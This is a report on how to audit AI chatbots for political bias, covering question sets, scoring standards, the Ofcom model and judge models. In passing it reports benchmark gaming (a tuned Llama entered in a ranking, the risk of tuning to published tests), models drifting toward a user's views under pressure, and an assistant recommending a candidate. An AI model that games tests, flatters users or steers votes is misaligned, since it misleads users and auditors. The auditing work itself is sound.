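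Auditors tend to write neutral questions in complete sentences and ask each one once. Real users often explain what they want and then ask for more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election. She asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. An auditor who asked only one neutral question about the race would probably have missed that recommendation.

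Small pieces of context can also change an answer. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* tested prompts that a German official might write, varying the politician who would receive the advice. In one case, replacing a Social Democrat with a Christian Democrat reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence "most strongly supports". The effect did not appear in every case, and the tests were small and used the API. Context can come from the account as well. States United's *AI and Elections* includes answers that Google's AI gave to an account with a history of browsing election-sceptic material, alongside answers from a private browsing session.

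The exact wording of real users' questions is hard to get. AlgorithmWatch reports that a freedom of information request yielded only seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, and that the British government rejected requests for longer lists as "vexatious". Many researchers have instead used questions from surveys and political quizzes, such as the Political Compass, in which a person agrees or disagrees with 62 statements. Such tests are easy to score, and researchers can compare a model's choices with those of people who took the same survey.

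Users rarely ask an assistant to choose from a fixed set of answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers to the Political Compass test changed depending on how researchers forced them to choose, and changed again when the models could answer freely. Minici and colleagues also warn that questionnaires and forced choices may overestimate bias compared with natural questions.

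The Oversight Board's opinion questions, which demanded a yes or no, show two further problems. The models refused to answer 41% of them, so models that rarely refused, such as Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, had a disproportionate effect on the results. A count of yeses and noes can also mislead because it leaves out the models' explanations. The models were more likely to say that there were no good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government, which looks like support for that government, but they often cited the danger to protesters.

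IssueBench, which Röttger, Hinck and colleagues published in 2025, bases its prompts on real conversations between users and models. From these, the researchers extracted 212 political issues and about 3,900 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about". They combined every issue with every template and phrased each issue neutrally, favourably and unfavourably, which produced 2.49 million prompts. A stance in one essay may be due to chance, so they tested whether it persisted across thousands of templates. Leading models showed persistent stances on many issues, and these were mostly the same from model to model. On the issues that the researchers could compare with American opinion, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones.

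IssueBench has limits as a tool for auditing default answers. Its prompts are in English and ask for a piece of writing, while many users just want information. People whose conversations end up in research collections may also differ from other users, and some prompts sound odd because issues and templates were combined automatically. An auditor would do better to reuse the method than the prompts themselves, by collecting real phrasings in the country concerned and applying each to many issues.

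### Languages and countries

Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a study published in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers think that text shaped by governments had influenced the training data, though they found no evidence that any government had deliberately targeted chatbots.

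*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) examines accuracy, sourcing and language gaps in answers about American elections. To measure language gaps, an auditor has to ask the same questions in every language, but a literal translation may change the question. For example, "pro-life" is partisan in English but may just sound odd when translated literally. Auditors could adopt the European Social Survey's procedure, in which two translators work separately and then settle their differences with a reviewer.

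A list of disputes that works in one country can mislead in another. The death penalty divides American parties, but Germany abolished it in its constitution in 1949. British parties usually leave votes on abortion to each MP's conscience. An assistant could handle both subjects perfectly and still be slanted on issues that divide German parties, such as the constitutional limit on government borrowing or a speed limit on motorways. The same answer can also score differently from one country to another. A paragraph that treats tax-funded health care as normal would look left-wing to many Americans, but in Britain all the main parties say they support such a system.

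The Dutch results show that an American left-right scale can fail badly. The chatbots gave 30% of their recommendations to the PVV and 25% to GroenLinks-PvdA, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). On such a scale, those figures nearly cancel out, and an auditor might report only a slight tilt to the right. Because the authority had written profiles for every party, it found the real fault, which was that the chatbots neglected the centre and most smaller parties.

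### Contested questions and settled facts

The hardest choice is which questions to treat as contested. An assistant fails if it gives only one side of a contested question or presents a settled fact as open to debate. Whoever classifies the questions therefore partly determines the audit's result before any answers are collected.

Schools have long had the same problem in deciding what to teach as controversial. The philosopher Robert Dearden proposed that a question is controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. By that test, it is settled that vaccines don't cause autism, even if many people believe they do. The simplest test is whether many people disagree, which an auditor can check with a poll. But that would make any falsehood contested once enough people believed it, and a party could change an assistant's score by loudly denying a fact.

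Dearden's test depends on somebody's judgment of what is reasonable, which can be wrong. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as more scientists and officials called for a proper investigation of a possible laboratory origin. An auditor who had marked the question as settled in March would have penalised an assistant for an answer that many experts soon found acceptable.

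| Question | Do many people disagree? | Does the evidence leave room for disagreement? | Treat as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have human activities caused most recent global warming? | Yes | No | Settled |
| Did the Ottoman Empire commit genocide against the Armenians? | Yes, above all in Turkey | Little, according to most genocide scholars | Settled, noting Turkey's denial |
| Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Yes | Yes, and it depends on the size of the increase | Contested, on the evidence |
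| Should Germany tax wealth? | Yes | Yes, because it depends on values as well as facts | Contested, on values |
| When does registration close in Texas? | No | No | Settled |

Many questions mix fact and value judgement. "Is immigration out of control?" contains a factual question about numbers and a judgement about how many people a country should admit. Splitting it lets the auditor check the numbers for accuracy and only the judgement for balance. The audit should also include the mixed version, because people ask it that way.

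Two people with opposed politics could separately sort the questions into settled and contested. The auditor would keep the labels they agree on and report the remaining questions as a third group. Readers could then recalculate the scores, counting that group first as settled and then as contested. If the ranking of assistants changes, it depends on the sorting and is unreliable. A sorter determined to deny a fact could keep it out of the settled group. The auditor can make this harder by requiring a written reason with evidence and publishing it, though some well-established facts would probably still end up in the third group.

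### Published or secret questions

If an auditor publishes the questions, other researchers can repeat the audit and critics can spot loaded wording. Companies can also correct their assistants' errors, which helps users if the corrections extend beyond the tested questions, but often they may not. Schaul and Duncan report that after the Post contacted the companies about its voter guides, Amazon paused Alexa's ability to make them and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT responded. The owner of the website that had led ChatGPT to make an error about Burke County corrected the page. Rerunning the test might turn up fewer errors, but it would not show whether the assistants had become better at telling voters about their district in an ordinary conversation.

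Evidence from other fields suggests that models adapt to known tests. In 2024, a team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote about 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models showed little difference. In April 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking of chatbots, where it came second. The version that Meta released to the public later ranked far lower. Nobody seems to have shown that a company has tuned an assistant to a published set of political questions, but doing so would be easy and hard to detect from outside.

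Secret questions prevent this tuning but require more trust in the auditor. A hostile auditor could choose questions to embarrass one company, and outsiders could not repeat the work. Secrecy also conflicts with the safeguard that a state auditor should publish its questions before collecting any answers. An auditor could partly address these problems by publishing a digital fingerprint of the question file in advance, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. When the auditor later releases the questions, anyone can confirm that they are unchanged. A second institute with different politics could also check the questions for slant before the audit.

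Questions also stop being fully secret once the auditor asks them, because the company receives them. If the auditor uses ordinary accounts, the company would find it hard to pick them out from billions of others. But some companies train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, so a question could end up in the training data by accident. An auditor should therefore replace secret questions regularly.

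### A set of 600 questions

An auditor in Germany that wants 600 questions for the next federal election could choose 50 topics and ask about each in four wordings, with every wording in German, Turkish and Russian. It would include Turkish and Russian because many German citizens speak them at home.

| Subject | Example | Topics | Questions | Of which secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rules | How to apply for a postal vote | 12 | 144 | 60 |
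| Parties' positions | What each party says about a wealth tax | 10 | 120 | 48 |
| News | Whether the government has passed its budget | 10 | 120 | 48 |
| Criticism of leaders | A limerick mocking the chancellor | 6 | 72 | 24 |
| Rights, identity and history | Whether teachers may wear headscarves | 12 | 144 | 60 |
| Total | | 50 | 600 | 240 |

About two thirds of the topics are mainly factual, which matches what people seem to ask. The leaders would include foreign ones, so that the auditor can compare refusals as the Oversight Board did. Each language gets 200 questions. For Turkish and Russian, this is far more than their share of speakers would justify, but with fewer questions the auditor might miss a difference between languages. The auditor can weight the results afterwards to estimate what the average user receives.

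Each question would have four wordings. One would be a complete, neutral sentence, and another a few words of the kind people type into a search box. In the other two, the user would mention supporting a particular party. These two wordings would produce 100 questions in each language, so a lottery could assign 20 to each of Germany's five main parties. Two reviewers with opposing views would sort the topics into settled and contested before anyone collected answers.

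The auditor would publish 30 topics and keep them for years to measure change. The other 20, drawn by lottery from the same list, would start out secret. Every three months, the auditor would publish five of them with all the answers and draw five new ones, so all 20 would be replaced within a year. News topics would need questions that still work after the answer changes, such as "Who is the chancellor?"

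If an assistant improved on the published topics but not on the secret ones, its maker might have tuned it to the test. But the gap could also arise by chance, because topics differ in difficulty. If the share of good answers varies between topics with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 17 points between 30 published topics and 20 secret ones. More wordings or repeats would hardly help, because they add answers without adding topics. Using 100 topics in two wordings each would keep the total at 600 questions and reduce the gap that chance could produce to about 12 points, but the auditor would learn less about how wording changes the answers. With either design, a gap in a single round would be weak evidence of tuning, but a gap that persisted as new secret topics were introduced would call for an explanation from the company.

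## Choosing the standard for a good answer

The same answers can pass or fail an audit depending on the marking rule. In June 2026, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure fell to 15.8% without the Post's instructions on length and style and its most lopsided questions. Under a stricter marking rule, 72.6% of those same answers showed at least some preference for the left.

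Companies and researchers judge answers by at least six standards. Depending on the standard, an assistant must treat opposing requests alike, avoid listed kinds of bias, seem unslanted to readers from both parties, give arguments from both sides, get its facts right, or follow its company's published rules. No law specifies which standard to use. The US government defines neutrality for the AI systems it buys but sets no passing score.

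### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

Two users with opposite politics should get equally good help. If an assistant writes a detailed essay in favour of Democratic health policy, it should write an equally detailed one for Republican health policy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of this standard that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The pairs cover nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and requests for evidence. A judge model compares the two answers in each pair. If one side gets three careful paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points, the pair scores badly.

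In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. It ran Claude with the Claude app's system prompt but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It also found that system prompts can noticeably change the result, so ChatGPT itself might have scored higher or lower than GPT-5 did.

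An auditor who compares paired answers doesn't have to decide what an ideal answer would be, as with the Oversight Board's matched protest flyers. The comparison also reveals faults that nobody could see in a single answer. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the earlier Opus 4.8 was more likely to give one side of a pair the fuller treatment, or to attach disclaimers to only one of the two answers.

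Equal treatment is hard to define, though. When Anthropic had GPT-5 mark a sample of the same answers, the two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The test also covers mostly American politics, assesses one reply at a time, and gives every topic the same weight whether or not voters care about it. It reveals little about how an assistant answers plain questions. An assistant could write excellent essays for and against the death penalty and still say yes to everyone who asks whether the country should abolish it.

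### Absence of listed kinds of bias

In its test of about 500 questions, OpenAI checks each answer separately for five faults it defined: belittling the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several legitimate views exist, and refusing to answer without a valid reason. A judge model scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1.

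In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, the worst of which, o3, scored 0.138. That score is hard to interpret because OpenAI sets no pass mark, and even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity don't score zero. The breakdown is more informative. Bias mostly took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or emotional escalation, and it was rare when the question was neutral or only slightly slanted. Emotionally charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones, a difference that an auditor who asked only neutral questions would miss.

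OpenAI's list of five faults doesn't include factual errors, so an answer with a false crime statistic could still get a perfect score. OpenAI also left out behaviour tied to web search, including the choice of sources.

OpenAI then applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. But that is a percentage of all responses, including recipes, homework and computer code. If 5% of the responses were political, the low end of what Jonathan Nagler found in samples of real queries, the rate among political responses could be as high as 0.2%. If only 1% were political, that rate could be as high as 1%. Even 0.01% of a billion responses would be 100,000. The estimate is fairly reassuring about everyday use for anyone who accepts OpenAI's list and judge, but nobody outside the company can repeat it without the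 logs.

### Slant that readers perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall count an answer as slanted if readers see a slant in it, and they treat the finding as most convincing when readers of both parties see the same slant. They put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies, removed the models' names and had Americans compare the answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

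*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. The slant people saw in OpenAI's models was four times as strong as in Google's. Their average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, while they rated models from Elon Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. In a later round, which covered models released by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok ranked first, according to Free Systems.

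One question was whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. People rated that answer as left-leaning, one from Google's Gemini as neutral, and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

The standard depends on the readers, so it can change with the country and the year. A company might also be able to improve its score with superficial changes. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and people trusted those answers more. Google's neutral answer on the death penalty also gave strong arguments from both sides, but another model could add such words and change little else. Harrison notes that surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly.

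### Arguments from both sides

The Post reused the questions, but a reporter judged the answers instead of the public, using a simpler rule. Schaul asked six models through the API for answers of no more than 30 words, in language for a 14-year-old. The reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments. The share was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model from the right-wing social network Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%. GPT-5.5 took an exclusively right-leaning position only once. With 30 questions, the gap between Claude and Grok is one answer.

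Two of the companies disputed the results. OpenAI said it had built ChatGPT to be objective by default and could not replicate the findings. Google said Gemini favours no ideology and that it could not reproduce the one-sided answers, which numbered only about two. Anthropic did not contest the numbers but said the test does not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context. DeepSeek, Gab and SpaceX, which now owns Grok, did not respond.

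The LessWrong reanalysis gives Anthropic's complaint some support. It got results similar to the Post's for GPT-5.5 and Claude when it used the Post's prompt, which makes OpenAI's failure to replicate them puzzling. But left-only answers became rarer with every change to the conditions.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
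| Same prompt without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Part of the effect seemed to come from a line telling the models not to give "the essay" a title, perhaps because an essay usually argues for one side. The 30-word length can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini covered both sides in the same space. GPT-5.5 mostly didn't cover both, though it evidently could have.

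The last row depends on a debatable choice to keep only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That left 95 answers per model, apparently from 19 of the 30 questions. The rule sensibly removes a question about conquering foreign territory, but it also removes the questions on which a model's answer is least likely to include anything in favour of the right, so the share was bound to fall. Neither test examined the default answer that a user of the app would get, because the Post added instructions that no ordinary user gives and the reanalysis removed the system prompt.

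### Accurate facts and the company's own rules

Factual accuracy is the easiest standard to defend. An answer passes if it matches the evidence available on the day it appeared and includes everything the user needed, such as the congressional district missing from many of the Post's voter guides. Official records settle most questions about voting. But accuracy can't settle a question of values, and accurate sentences can still mislead if they give only one side.

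An auditor can also use a company's own published rules as the standard and check whether its models follow them. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpecEval* for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They divided the rules into 118 statements, used a model to generate 20 test questions for each, and had each company's models judge their own answers. They reasoned that a model should at least satisfy its maker's rules when judged by its maker's own model.

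Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that Google's score may be unfair, because its rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and it is unclear whether they still apply to Google's models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation than it did on average, but OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

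A good answer can fail when it is marked strictly against a badly worded rule. Under one of OpenAI's rules, models were to help prevent imminent harm by giving a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR would have prevented the harm.

### How a model can pass one test and fail another

According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well on mirrored requests as Opus 4.7, which scored 95% according to AI Productivity. Yet 43% of Opus 4.8's answers to the Post contained only left-leaning arguments. Both results can be right because the tests differed. Anthropic mostly asked Claude to help one side and then the other, and compared the help it gave. The Post asked an open question and let Claude choose what to say in 30 words.

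Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test, came last of five in a benchmark from the testing company Vetto. It passed 30% of the time on the first attempt, while Grok 4.3 passed 72%. Vetto's scenarios use characters with different political leanings, and in the most common failure, the model drifted towards a character's views under sustained pressure. A model that presents both sides in its first answer may still shift towards a user's views if the user keeps pressing.

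The same answers can look balanced or biased depending on the standard used to score them. Of the 95 answers that GPT-5.5 gave in the last stage of the LessWrong reanalysis, 81.1% included arguments from both sides. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic rescored them, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, and 67.4% were left of centre overall, though only 10.5% were solidly left. Claude did better on every measure, but 29.5% of its answers still showed some leftward preference, although none had been scored as left-only. As a reader commented under the post, a model could mention both sides every time and still choose the left-wing policy whenever someone asks it to choose.

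### One answer marked six ways

Suppose that a user asks whether the United States should keep the death penalty, and an assistant gives this invented answer:

> Supporters of the death penalty say it gives the worst murderers what they deserve and can bring relief to victims' families. Opponents reply that courts make mistakes: about 200 people sentenced to death since 1973 have been exonerated. Capital cases also cost more than life imprisonment, and studies show that executions don't deter murder. People who weigh these points differently reach different conclusions.

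| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | No score yet | The auditor needs a pair, such as a request for the case for keeping it and another for the case against |
| Absence of listed biases | Mild fault | No opinion, insult, escalation or refusal, but uneven coverage: 17 words for and 33 against |
| Perceived slant | Unknown, perhaps slightly left | Only a panel can say; the one figure supports abolition |
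| Arguments from both sides | Pass | Each side gets at least one argument |
| Factual accuracy | Fails on one claim | The research on deterrence is inconclusive |
| The company's own rules (Anthropic's, if Claude had written it) | Mostly passes | Several perspectives, neutral terms and no unsolicited opinion, but one inaccurate claim |

A test of balance can easily miss an error like the claim about deterrence. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing studies could not show whether capital punishment raises the murder rate, lowers it or has no effect. The invented answer treats this lack of evidence as evidence for one side. It would have been accurate to say, "Studies don't show that executions deter murder."

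Averaging the six verdicts would hide that error and the reason for every other mark. It would be more useful for an auditor to report the verdict on each standard separately, and to say in advance which standards count towards a pass.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Schaul reports that many scholars think no answer about politics can be neutral. A middle position is still a position, and it tends to help whichever side is already stronger. If an assistant always replies that a proposed reform has good arguments for and against, the existing law stays in place, which suits the people who like it. Somebody also has to decide which sides to include. An answer that compares the Democratic and Republican health care plans leaves out socialists and libertarians.

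The political middle also moves over time. The LessWrong reanalysis notes that before Trump, most Republicans proudly cited the evidence against tariffs. On any scale tied to the parties, a model that had given the same sceptical answer about tariffs for 15 years would be rated further left now than at the start.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would make the default as neutral as it could, but that the solution was to let users personalise ChatGPT, because "neutral" means different things to different people. Personalisation does not settle what the default should be. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups.

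Jillian Fisher and colleagues accepted in a 2025 paper that AI cannot be completely politically neutral, but argued for approximating neutrality. They drew on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Their techniques include declining to answer, presenting all reasonable views, disclosing a slant, and letting people choose among systems with different politics. All of these have drawbacks. For example, a refusal gives the user nothing, and Hall wonders whether it is good for people to choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

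For an audit, the argument for approximation is better. A panel can agree that one answer favours a party more than another does without agreeing on where the exact centre lies. The sceptics are right about the narrower claim that an auditor has no basis for certifying an assistant as neutral.

### When the evidence favours one side

A standard that rewards balance can reward a bad argument. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. This made its answer the balanced one under the Post's rule. The LessWrong reanalysis objects that most Republicans would also reject conquest, so an answer against it isn't distinctively left-wing. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights,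 and that a model could argue for them only by treating facts or basic rights as open to debate.

Newspapers have made the mistake of giving equal weight to views with unequal evidence. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural causes alone explain it, long after most climate scientists had rejected the second view. Gemini made a cruder version of the same mistake in February 2024. When asked whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, it replied that this was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer.

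The opposite mistake is to present a value judgment as a finding. Economists can estimate what a tariff costs consumers, but their estimate doesn't settle whether a country should pay that price to keep a steel industry. The reanalysis also cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, in which training a model only to prefer truthful statements still tended to make it lean modestly left. This may be because the evidence favours the left on some disputed questions or because the training data was itself slanted, and an auditor who dismissed either explanation would be taking a side.

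Hall wants models to set out the main perspectives when evidence is mixed or values compete, and to give a clear answer when the evidence is overwhelming. An auditor who has already split mixed questions into fact and value can apply the matching standard to each part. Perceived slant is a risky standard for settled facts. Hall thinks people may see an "I'll just tell you facts" tone as biased in itself, and plans to test this. If that proves right, a panel rating slant would mark down assistants for accurate answers about climate change.

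### Due impartiality in British broadcasting

For decades, British law has required broadcasters to be impartial without demanding equal time for every view. The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to enforce "due impartiality" in news and in programmes about political controversies. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". On major controversies, a broadcaster must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight.

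The qualification helps with settled facts. In August 2017, Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and climate sceptic, claimed on BBC radio that average global temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. Ofcom found that the BBC had broken the related rule on due accuracy because the interviewer had not sufficiently challenged him. The BBC could invite a sceptic as long as it did not treat a false statement as one side of a debate.

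Ofcom mostly acts on complaints. It reviews the programme, asks the broadcaster to respond, and publishes a reasoned decision. For serious or repeated breaches, it can order the broadcaster to air a correction or Ofcom's findings, fine it and, for most channels, revoke its licence. It fined the Russian channel RT £200,000 in 2019 over seven programmes, mostly about Syria and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, and the courts upheld the decision. In 2024 it fined GB News £100,000 over an hour-long programme in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, faced little challenge as he answered an audience's questions.

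In February 2025, the High Court overturned two of Ofcom's decisions against GB News because Ofcom had misapplied the distinction between news and current affairs programmes. Ministers appoint Ofcom's chair, so broadcasters also have some reason to worry about political pressure. The United States had a rule with a similar aim, the Fairness Doctrine, from 1949 to 1987. According to Free Systems, many people believe it led stations to avoid controversial subjects altogether. An assistant could do the same, which is another reason to count refusals.

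Due impartiality could guide an auditor's scorers, except where Ofcom lets broadcasters achieve balance over a series of linked programmes. Ofcom allows this because the same audience can follow the whole series. Users of an assistant don't see each other's answers, so a left-leaning answer to one user doesn't make up for a right-leaning answer to another, and balance would have to come within each conversation. Reasoned decisions also take time, so a panel could write them for the few dozen answers that scorers dispute most, but not for all 12,000 that a large audit collects.

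### Auditing companies against their own promises

If outsiders can't agree on a standard, they can hold each company to its own spec for how its models should behave. Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, proposes that developers regularly report how well their models follow their specs. For every behaviour in the spec, the company would publish a test result or explain why it had none. It would also measure adherence after release, list serious violations, and describe its internal safeguards. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt led to frequent antisemitic comments. Chan notes that the risk framework xAI issued the following month described no measures to prevent such changes.

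If each company is held to its own rules, no regulator or professor has to define fairness for everyone, and the company can hardly call the standard biased. Assistants can also differ, so an openly conservative one could pass. Gab advertises Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", but in the Post's test it gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. Arya looks better than GPT-5.5 if the standard is balance, but it seems to fail Gab's own standard.

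OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do, so when an answer fails against the spec, it may only mean that training hasn't caught up. An auditor should therefore record which version of the spec applied and test again after a few months. The spec covers the model but not other parts of the product, such as memory and filters. But OpenAI does make one firm promise about ChatGPT itself, never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose. An auditor with access to the system prompts could check them for instructions that break this promise.

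Judging an assistant against its company's own spec rewards vague promises. A company that promises the best case for each side can fail an audit, but a promise that the assistant "aims to be helpful on political topics" is too vague to test. Chan acknowledges that pressure to show adherence could lead companies to make their specs vaguer or leave out the difficult parts. A company is also unlikely to disclose a deliberate slant in its spec. Many companies would have no spec to audit against, since by Chan's count only OpenAI and Anthropic had published one.

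Companies would gain much less from making untestable promises if auditors reported how many they made. Suppose that one company makes 40 testable promises about political answers and keeps 34, while another makes 40 promises of which only ten are testable, and keeps all ten. A simple adherence rate would put the second company ahead, by 100% to 85%. If the auditor instead reports 34 kept and six broken for the first company, and ten kept and 30 untestable for the second, readers can see that the first has committed itself to more.

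The auditor could also give every assistant the same basic tests of voting facts and mirrored requests, so that the audit covers companies without a spec. It should keep dated copies of the specs, because a company that breaks a promise may delete it before the next audit.

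## Collecting and scoring the answers

An assistant's score also depends on how the auditor collected the answers and who marked them. Suppose an auditor asks each question once, from one account on one afternoon, and has a single model mark the answers. An average slant of half a point could then come from the assistant, the account, the day, the marker or chance. A careful procedure can rule out most of the explanations other than the assistant.

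### Asking the questions

Every question needs a new chat, because an answer about tariffs may depend on what the assistant has just written about immigration. Wang and colleagues, who compared apps with APIs, also used a browser profile with no cookies or history for each of their five rounds. They spread the rounds over several accounts, so a problem with one account would have affected only some of the answers.

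The auditor should keep each assistant on the company's default settings for new users throughout. Wang and colleagues turned web search off, which made sense for their comparison, but an auditor of default answers should leave it on if that is the default. The auditor should also put each question to all the assistants at about the same time. Otherwise, if a minister resigns on Tuesday, one assistant's answer on Monday may differ from another's on Wednesday only because of the resignation.

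*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes software for experiments on AI agents and reports 3,000 trials run with it, in which six models answer questions about the midterms. The software can run trials in random order, so that a model update halfway through doesn't affect one experimental condition more than another. It records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the company reported, because a name may not always refer to the same underlying model. An auditor who uses an app can record only the name shown on the screen.

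For each answer, the auditor should save the exact question, the full text with its links, a screenshot, the date and time, the location of the internet connection, the type of account, the settings and the version of the app. The auditor should also log failed attempts, because what looks like a technical fault can be a refusal. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, found that DeepSeek often refused with the error message "Content Exists Risk".

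### Scoring with judge models

At one minute per answer, one person would need 200 hours to score 12,000 answers, and an audit of slant needs readers from at least two parties. Auditors therefore leave most of the scoring to judge models, but some measurements need no judge. For example, a program can compare a registration deadline in an answer with the official one, and the Algorithms+Elections Project measured the length of ChatGPT's answers, the sources they cited and which candidate they named first.

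Simple rules can also catch many refusals. Dai and colleagues read each model's first batch of responses, listed typical phrases such as "I can't comply with", and had a program search later responses for them. Anyone can check such a rule, but it misses refusals that use other phrases. Some models, GPT-5 in particular, returned altered text without any sign of a refusal, and the team left these cases out of its refusal rates.

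Slant has no such shortcut, and judge models have known faults. In a 2023 study, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same two answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They also padded some answers with a reworded list of points already made, and two of the three judges they tested nearly always preferred the padded version. Companies have since replaced those models, but both tests are still cheap to run on a new judge.

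Judges may also favour text like their own. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered just as good. The Algorithms+Elections Project had GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score ChatGPT's answers, so one of its two judges came from the company under study. Using judges from different companies helps if their faults differ, but models trained on much the same text may share a political slant.

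An auditor can test a judge for political slant with invented candidates. The auditor writes an answer that favours the Republican, makes a copy with the party labels swapped, and has the judge score both on the scale from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). A fair judge would give opposite scores, such as +1 and −1. If the scores are +0.6 and −1.2, their average is −0.3, which suggests that the judge places answers 0.3 points too far towards the Democrats. Real candidates work less well because swapping their parties makes the answer false, which may affect the score.

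The scoring should also be blind. The auditor removes the assistant's name and any other sign of where an answer came from, then shuffles the answers, so that the scorer, whether a person or a model, can't mark an answer down because of the company behind it.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two scorers is the share of answers they score alike, but this can flatter them. Forum AI reported that its judges agreed with its experts' consensus 86% of the time. Suppose that two scorers agree on 86 of 100 answers, and that each calls 85 of them fair and 15 slanted. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would still have agreed on 74.5% of the answers (0.85² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

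kappa = (0.86 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.45

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each scorer had called half the answers slanted, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. On a seven-point scale, the auditor can use a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between +1 and +2 as smaller than one between −3 and +3.

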